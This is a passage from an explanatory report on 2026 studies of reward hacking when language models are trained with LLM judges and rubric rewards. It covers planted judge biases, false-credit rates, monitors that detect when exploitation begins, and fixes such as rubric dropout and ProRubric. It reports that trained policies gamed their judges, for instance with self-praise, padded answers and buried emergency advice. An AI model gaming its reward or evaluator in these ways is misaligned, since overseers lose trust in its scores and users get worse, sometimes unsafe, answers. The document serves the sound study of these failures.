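A ratio of 1 means that successful and unsuccessful answers had the feature equally often. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so every update towards better answers also pushed the policy away from self-praise, which partly cancelled the bonus. Features with a ratio near 1 were not pushed down in this way and spread early.

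The explanation is plausible, but six runs are weak evidence for it, and the ratio depends on the period chosen. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for wording on HealthBench. By those values, exploitation of format should have begun first, but it began 210 steps after exploitation of wording. The size of the bonus also mattered, since exploitation of wording on HealthBench began at step 70 instead of step 133 when the bonus's weight was raised from 0.3 to 1.0.

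Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Format was the exception, which Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute to its difficulty. Even when the prompt asked for the required format, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

The policy showed no sign of exploiting the judge's bias in the two remaining settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that these features are too rare in such answers for the policy to have come across them during training. This is plausible because a judge can only favour a feature that appears in at least one of the drafts. The same bias can therefore inflate scores in one training run and have no effect in another.

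Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether exploitation can be detected without the clean score. They gave an LLM agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six exploited runs and asked it to find when exploitation began. The better version compared early and late answers, and its estimates were off from the official onset by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that checked sampled checkpoints one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The test left out the two runs without exploitation, so it did not measure the false alarm rate. The planted habits were also fairly conspicuous, and a subtler one could be harder to find.

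The clean judge lacks the planted bonus, but it can still make other errors. Two of the authors checked it by scoring answers from 24 sampled training steps with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This is a single average for all the runs, so it cannot show whether the judge's errors grew during training.

### Exploited models on another judge's benchmark

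The CHERRL result most relevant to circular evaluation comes from testing the trained models on other benchmarks. For the in-domain test, CHERRL used IFBench for the models trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench for the others. IFBench uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. CHERRL also used two general tests: Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing.

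| Training data | Planted bias | In-domain test | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 31.7 (IFBench), 42.8 (HealthBench) | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct | None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | None | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
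| HealthBench | Wording | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

Every exploited model did worse on its in-domain test than the model trained on the same data without a planted bias, but four of the six scored within a point of the starting model on Arena-Hard. The clearest case is the self-praising VerInstruct model, which scored 8 points lower than the starting model on IFBench but slightly higher on Arena-Hard. Its Arena-Hard score was also 2 points higher than that of the model trained without a planted bias, so someone who had only the Arena-Hard scores would have preferred the exploited model.

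Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the pairwise judge on Arena-Hard happens to favor the same habits as the planted bias. They did not test this hypothesis, for instance by removing the habits from the answers and having the judge compare them again. Other explanations are possible, since all the Arena-Hard scores lie between 7.0 and 10.7, which left a weak model little room to fall, and the habits may have appeared less often on Arena-Hard's questions. There were also exceptions to the pattern, as the format model on VerInstruct and the self-praise model on HealthBench did lose points. On WritingBench, all six exploited models scored below the corresponding model without a planted bias.

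*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of judges sharing an error. The study repeated the 2022 design with LLM judges, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and Qwen3 models that had learned from its scores as the training judges. When the training judges scored without reasoning first, the gold score rose and then fell, as in 2022. When they had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising, which looked like real improvement.

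Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it earned its high scores with text that did not do what the user had asked. The gold judge had missed this throughout. GPT-4.1 also missed it when judging the policy on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, with a different prompt and pairwise comparisons instead of scores. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Two policies trained from other starting models scored lower on that benchmark.

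GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, and the training judge had learned from the gold judge, so the three were far from independent. Another experiment suggests that the link between the two judges mattered. Liu and colleagues trained new reasoning judges to match the gold judge's scores without showing them its reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold judge almost as well as before (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained with these new judges got high scores only from them and low scores from the gold judge.

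## What happens to the gains when a judge from another family grades them

If a judge's bias grows during training, a grading judge that doesn't share the bias should measure a smaller gain. Two experiments from 2026 tested this with rubric rewards. Both trained small models on verdicts from OpenAI's judges, then had stronger models, including some from other developers, regrade the answers.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

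In an experiment from May 2026, a team at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers with the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judge, so only the graders differed.

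The questions and rubrics came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an automatically built collection of about 110,000. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the criteria, so two of the three model families on the panel had helped write the criteria they applied.

Before training, the team measured how well each judge agreed with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model.

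| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credits what panel rejects | Rejects what panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. These rates reflect the judges' errors before the policy could exploit them.

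### How much of the new credit is false

To follow the errors through training, the team used an exploitation rate. It covers only criteria that the training judge has newly credited, meaning that the judge now marks them as met and did not do so earlier:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. The training judge credits four of them in an early answer, and the panel unanimously rejects one of those four. In a later answer, the judge credits the same four and five more. The panel accepts one of the five, splits on another and unanimously rejects three, so the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%. The judge's score rises from 0.4 to 0.9, but if split decisions count as credit, the panel's score rises only from 0.3 to 0.5.

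The criterion that the judge wrongly credited from the start is not counted in the rate. It raises the judge's score equally before and after training, so it adds to the level gap but not to the gain gap.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A larger policy did not solve the problem. In medical runs with the weak judge, the rate for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

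Even training with the weak judge produced some real improvement by the panel's standard. In medicine, the panel's consensus score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357, then slipped to 0.353. False credit became more common as training went on, so a developer who stopped early would have kept most of the real gain and less of the false gain.

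### Three recurring errors

For each false credit, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into types. Three types kept recurring, and one of the medical criteria can illustrate them all with invented answers. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

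- *Partial credit for a compound criterion.* The answer compares plasma with red cells but never mentions dilution, and the judge marks the whole criterion as met.
- *Treating implicit content as explicit.* The answer mentions only that haemoglobin readings usually fall in pregnancy. A doctor could infer the reason, and the judge gives credit as if the answer had stated it.
- *Imprecise matching of topics.* The answer reports that the heart pumps more blood during pregnancy. This is true and on a related topic, but it is a different claim.

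All three errors reward an answer for coming close to a criterion. A policy can do that easily by touching on many related points without developing any of them. A panel member made the diagnoses, so they depend on the panel having been right.

### When the panel and the training judge disagree

The training judge may be right when it disagrees with the panel, so the Scale AI team compared all the graders with medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict does not dominate. A perfect match scores 100.

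| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the experts about as well as the panel did, and slightly better than GPT-5.4. The reason to trust the panel more is therefore that training pushed the policy towards answers that GPT-OSS-120B overrates and put no direct pressure on the panel's own errors, not that the panel's members are better graders. This reason fails wherever the panel and the training judge make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues found that some policies get higher grades from judges not used in their training without doing better work, so no panel of models is ground truth. The comparison with experts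 also used GPT-4 models' answers to other questions, so it cannot show how accurate the panel is on a trained policy's answers.

The panel was only partly independent of the training judges, because OpenAI made both of them and also GPT-5.4, one of the panel's three members. If GPT-5.4 shared the training judges' leniency, the exploitation rate would be too low, because a criterion is left out of the count if any panel member accepts it. GPT-5.4 showed little sign of this leniency on the untrained model's answers, which it graded more strictly than the other two members did.

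A more serious limitation is that the panel differs from the weak judge in ability as well as in family. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini come from the same developer, yet training with GPT-OSS-120B produced far less false credit. The strength of the training judge clearly mattered in this experiment, but the effect of its family remains unknown. Isolating that effect would require regrading the answers with a judge that comes from another developer and is no better than the training judge.

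### A late reversal on HealthBench

The team also tested the medical policies on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 grades answers against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's assessments matched doctors' about as well as doctors' matched each other's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The scores below are out of 100.

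| Training judge | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.4 | 25.5 | 29.3 | 28.5 | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

In training with the weak judge, the score rose 7.8 points by step 200, where it peaked, and then fell 1.5 points. With the strong judge, it peaked later and higher and fell very little. The panel's scores followed a similar course, which makes it less likely that the late decline comes from a quirk of the panel or of the training rubrics. The final policy trained with the weak judge still scored 6.3 points above the starting model, so on this test the weak judge improved the model, but less than the strong judge did.

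### A warning sign that needs no judge

Regrading every checkpoint with three large models is expensive. The Scale AI team found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write an answer. Then they calculated the log-probability that the same policy assigns to this answer with the rubric in the prompt ($\ell_{\text{cond}}$) and with only the question ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the difference:

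$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{cond}}$$

Suppose the policy gives a typical word of the answer a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap per word is then ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. The policy has become more likely to write an answer that satisfies the rubric without seeing the rubric.

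With the strong judge, the gap kept closing. With the weak judge, it stopped closing partway through training and then widened. Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The team also used the gap to choose when to stop the medical runs with the weak judge. This led to the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and to one 75 steps too early for the largest. Stopping at these checkpoints lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while following the training judge's score to the end lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

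The answers grew most in the runs with the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, but the gap stopped closing in those runs. This is evidence against the explanation that the gap closes because longer answers contain more predictable filler.

In a check on this method, the untrained model was shown the medical rubric, and its answers scored 0.75 with the panel. The weak-judge run, which never saw the rubric, reached only about half that score at its highest. The model could already meet most of the criteria once it knew them, which suggests that much of the training taught it to guess what a rubric would contain. The gap measures progress in that guessing, so it cannot be used to detect faults in the rubric itself.

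### The same panel without the rubric

In all the panel scores so far, the judges could see the training rubric. The team also had the panel compare the untrained model's answers with those of the final medical policy from the strong-judge run, once with the rubric and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

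Both versions of the test produced a clear majority winner on 432 questions. On 304 of these (70%), the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. A developer who replaced the training judge with this panel but kept the rubric would have concluded that the model had improved, even though it lost most of these comparisons when the same three models judged without the rubric.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave it an overall score.

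| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges chose the untrained model on 68% to 73% of questions. The other runs also favoured the untrained model. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong judge. (The 0.95 was calculated slightly differently from the 1.02 in the table.) The trained model did best in science with the strong judge, but still won only 37.6% of comparisons overall.

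Judges grading without the rubric still had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors, to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer, and to rate conciseness before giving the overall score. These instructions count against the trained model's style, and a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. They are still reasonable standards for medical advice, and the trained model did make more incorrect claims than the untrained one.

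### Why the rubric rewarded worse answers

The likely reason is that most of the criteria check whether something is present. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they check, 90.2% of the weight was on content that should appear, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and 8.6% was on avoiding errors and other faults. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

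One of the rubrics in Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* shows how this can happen. The question asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers, and a single sentence could answer it. Yet some of the rubric's 16 criteria require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section with a particular title, two names for the condition that must each appear at least twice, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another criterion asks for a brief, direct statement of the age range, but an answer can open with one and then continue for several paragraphs, so a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can still reward a bloated answer.

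Li and colleagues left negative criteria out of RubricHub because including penalties in the reward lowered the trained model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to graders' low accuracy on negative criteria. But without penalties, there was little to restrain length and false statements.

The Scale AI team calls its explanation correlational and did not test it directly, for example by retraining with more weight on avoiding errors. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly varied with the number of criteria met. Longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

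HealthBench offers some support, since its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults and the conflict was milder there. Judges with those rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of the questions with a clear winner, while judges without them preferred the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

### Two curves that part during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang and colleagues, August 2026) shares a co-author, a rubric collection and the weak judge with Scale AI's earlier experiment, so the two are not fully independent, but it shows the timing in more detail. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical or scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a different benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the answers. The medical test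 was the hard part of HealthBench. The scientific test was 368 questions from *ResearchQA* (2025), for which GPT-4.1-mini had derived the criteria from survey articles.

On HealthBench, the scores from both judges rose at first. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On ResearchQA, the scores Claude gave fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

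When the two judges disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600, it accepted 87.7% of the positively weighted medical criteria, while Claude accepted 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini alone accepted 41.5% of the criteria, and Claude alone accepted 2.5%.

Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the gap between the judges' scores, since Claude may be a harsher grader. They rely only on the fact that one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. They argue that a constant bias cancels out of any change in score, so a fall in Claude's scores would have to reflect a fall in quality.

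They also acknowledge that the argument fails if Claude's bias changes along with the answers. For example, if Claude overlooks more facts in longer answers, its score could fall as answers grow even if their quality stayed the same. As evidence against this explanation, Yang and colleagues point out that late in training the answers had turned into templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion about structure while adding little content. This makes a real decline in quality likely, but does not establish how much of the fall in score it accounts for.

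The fall on ResearchQA needs particular caution because, late in training, every answer from the ordinary run reached the length limit. Claude was therefore probably grading many answers that were cut off. Unfinished answers are worse, but the fall might have been smaller with a higher limit.

### Dropping criteria at random

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues change the rubric at every step. The training code removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria before it computes the reward, but always keeps at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

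Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and not an established mechanism, that dropout makes narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its group because it meets a single criterion worth 5 points, and another because it meets five criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both leads average 2.5 points. But the narrow lead disappears half the time, while the broad one disappears only if all five criteria are removed, which happens about 3% of the time.

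The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench, peak | HealthBench, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science and barely changed the peaks, though dropping 60% of the criteria made the late medical score slightly worse than dropping none. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, Claude's score still fell by 18.0 points from its peak with 30% dropout and by 16.4 with 50%, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have preserved more of the gains than dropout did, but a developer needs a second judge or a similar signal to recognize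 the peak.

Almost every result comes from a single training run. In the exception, Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice on the medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the late scores were 23.1 and 26.2. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the whole medical benefit at 8 billion parameters. They also tested block dropout, a refinement that removes similarly worded criteria together so that a near-duplicate cannot keep rewarding the same trick. They report that it scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the same setting, but that figure compares the later run of each method. In the earlier pair of runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower. The benefit in science is more convincing because it is larger and appears at all three model sizes.

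Neither experiment trained a deep-research agent, since the policies answered each question in a single text without searching. Claude found that the 8-billion-parameter models met at most 0.5% of the ResearchQA criteria that require a particular citation. An agent that searches has other ways to improve, such as finding better sources, and other ways to mislead a judge, such as citing sources that don't support its claims.

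### Gains that survived a change of judge

Other work found gains that held up with a new judge. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports on Qwen3-8B policies that learned from rubrics a second model kept adapting. The main grading judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When GPT-4.1 regraded the same answers, the method still beat the untrained model on all four benchmarks. It also beat training on fixed rubrics from a much larger model, by 3.4 to 13.0 points. Changing the rubrics may have prevented some of the exploitation that fixed ones allow. But GPT-4.1 also rated one of Liu and colleagues' exploited policies above much stronger models, so its agreement offers limited reassurance.

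In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges that had no part in training and did not see the rubric ranked every rubric-trained policy above policies trained on retrieval signals alone. This compares rubric training with training on another reward, whereas Scale AI's panel compared a trained model with the untrained one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. One of the judges was a Mistral model with only 7 billion parameters, which may miss errors that a stronger judge would catch.

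*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) provides the closest evidence on research agents. The optimisation changed only the agent's prompt, not the model's weights. On 12 tasks not used in the optimisation, the original judges measured a gain of 0.069, while Claude Opus 4.8, from another family, measured 0.129. One of the authors also labelled 48 claim-citation pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Claude agreed with these labels at least as well as the original judge did, and where the two judges differed, the original was more lenient.

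A lenient judge can also understate a gain if it scores the original prompt's reports too highly, leaving less room for improvement. Twelve tasks are too few to be sure that the difference is real, though. An agent has far less opportunity to learn a judge's weaknesses through a rewritten prompt than through hundreds of updates to its weights.

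## What happens when the grading criteria change as well

A judge from another developer can correct the training judge's mistakes in applying a rubric, but not flaws in the rubric itself. Scale AI's experiment, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), showed that the same panel can prefer the trained model when grading with the rubric and the untrained model when grading without it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal when the judge stays the same and only the criteria change, then investigates the cause.

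### One judge, two sets of criteria

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions for 300 GRPO updates. The training judge was ByteDance's Doubao-mini, and the reward was a weighted sum of its verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the model's answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. The coverage score uses HealthBench's criteria for each question, most of which test for particular content. The appropriateness score uses HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

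Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and neither set was the training rubric. A developer who reported only coverage would have seen the gain and missed the loss, even with new questions, new physician-written criteria and a judge from another company, because the coverage criteria check for things similar to those in the training rubric.

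One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other requires the model either to ask for the information it needs about the baby or to give advice for the likely situations.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

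Suppose a man writes that his chest has hurt for an hour, and the answer he gets is graded with a rubric. The one critical criterion is that the answer tells him to call an ambulance. Four others are easy to meet: the answer mentions heartburn, muscle strain and stress, and suggests a symptom diary.

| Answer | Sum, equal weights | Sum, critical weight tripled | Credit only if all five hold |
|---|---|---|---|
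| Ambulance only | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Four easy items, no ambulance | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0 |
| All five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Under a weighted sum, each criterion an answer meets adds a fixed amount, whatever else the answer contains. An answer that meets only the four easy criteria therefore scores higher than one that gives only the advice that matters, to call an ambulance, even when that advice has three times the weight of each easy item. If an answer must meet all five criteria to score, meeting the four easy ones adds nothing unless it also advises calling an ambulance.

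The difference also shows in what the policy gains by improving. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer meets criterion *i*, and assume that the criteria are independent. With weights $w_i$, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at these rates:

$$\text{sum: } \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} \qquad\qquad \text{one group: } \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose the policy meets each of the four easy criteria 90% of the time and the critical one 20% of the time. Under the equally weighted sum, expected reward rises at a rate of 0.20 with the probability of meeting any one criterion. Under the group, the rate is 0.66 for the critical criterion (0.9⁴) and 0.15 for each easy one (0.2 × 0.9³). A triage decision is harder to learn than a mention of heartburn, so under the sum the same amount of training raises the reward more if it improves the mentions.

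This explains why training can neglect the decision, but not why appropriateness falls below its starting level, since the answer with all five items still has the highest sum. Appropriateness can fall only if the additions do harm that the training rubric doesn't penalise. In one of the trained model's answers, for example, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

Two other papers propose different fixes for related faults in the sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, and otherwise keeps the weighted sum. In the example with equal weights, this gives 0.20 for the ambulance alone, 0 for the four easy items and 1.00 for all five. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of which criteria depend on which others to reduce the credit for a point when the answer has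 missed its prerequisite. The sum is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). DR Tulu's rubric reward is a weighted average of this kind, so a research report that misses a central finding can also make up for it with minor points.

### What the reward favours before any training

The compensation argument can be tested without a training run. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They tested three rewards built from the same criteria. The first was the weighted sum. The second kept the wording but put the criteria into groups, each of which had to be met in full. The third was their own method, ProRubric.

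ProRubric has a language model sort a question's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which describes an error that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency, possible causes, the expected examination, and clear communication.

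| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the two effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one named item scores about six points higher under the weighted sum. Grouping removes the reward for naming, but neither grouped reward penalises the deletion much, which weakens the claim that grouping protects the critical decision. This is possibly because many of the untrained answers already failed the group containing the key advice, so they had no credit to lose.

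### Which changes to training reduce the loss

The researchers then retrained the model with one change at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded all the results below, and each trained model's score is an average over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
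| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, moderate KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum, plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
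| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Length may be part of the trained model's problem with appropriateness, but it isn't the whole explanation. The trained model writes four times as much as the untrained one, yet answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, and ProRubric did better with answers longer than those. Length could still be a partial cause because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

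The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. A moderate penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but the model then gained only 1.8 points of coverage. Tripling the weight of critical criteria had no benefit, as in the invented example, although this run also gave no weight to duplicate and formatting criteria and penalised needless tests.

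Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, or 38%, without reducing coverage, but its score of 36.8 is still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. Its reward is a sum across groups, so adding material still raises it.

A much simpler change did equally well. When the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, appropriateness reached 36.7. Gunjal and colleagues had already tried this method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the single-rating method scored 47.6, slightly above ProRubric's 45.8. None of the successful variants scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

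The researchers conclude that the method of aggregation causes the collapse in medicine, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blamed faults that rubrics omit. The researchers' own results support both explanations. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points with the weighted sum unchanged, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count the new criterion as part of their method because it made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight and is almost the same as the consensus criteria. But the result shows that a missing criterion accounts for some of the loss.

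The researchers also fine-tuned the same model to imitate answers that RubricHub supplies, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and HealthBench coverage was about the same as ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7). So selecting answers by rubric score did not cause the harm by itself. But imitation lowered the score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, by 5.7 points, compared with 0.1 for ProRubric.

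### A judge from the training judge's family

The researchers also had Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, grade the untrained and trained models.

| Grading judge | Change in coverage | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | +17.7 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |

As measured by the related judge, Doubao-lite, the coverage gain was more than three times as large and the loss less than a third as large. Doubao-lite was also more lenient, relative to DeepSeek, on the trained models' answers. Among all the positively weighted consensus criteria, the share that Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek rejected was 27.5% on the untrained model's answers and between 44% and 46% on the trained models' answers. This kind of growth in bias produces a gain gap, although the comparison here is between two judges rather than between a judge and experts. Doubao-lite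 may also be a weaker judge, so model family is not the only possible reason for the difference.

Even this judge found a loss when it used the consensus criteria. Changing the criteria revealed the loss with either judge, but a new judge still found a gain when it used the coverage criteria.

Appropriateness also fell, from 33.7 to 14.4, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna served as a third judge. It scored ProRubric at 20.3 and the plain grouping at 22.4, so the advantage of ProRubric's rewriting depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's paragraphs and judged the method, so its scores for ProRubric are partly circular. When Doubao-lite wrote the paragraphs instead, appropriateness in a single run was 38.1, compared with 39.8 for the original version of that run, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's double role seems to have mattered little.

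### Doctors wrote the criteria, but a model applied them

No physician graded the trained model's answers. To check whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro could substitute for physicians, the researchers had it grade answers that physicians had already graded against the consensus criteria. Its balanced F1 score for agreement with the physicians was 0.62 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on the criteria about complex responses, scoring 0.45 compared with the physicians' 0.57.

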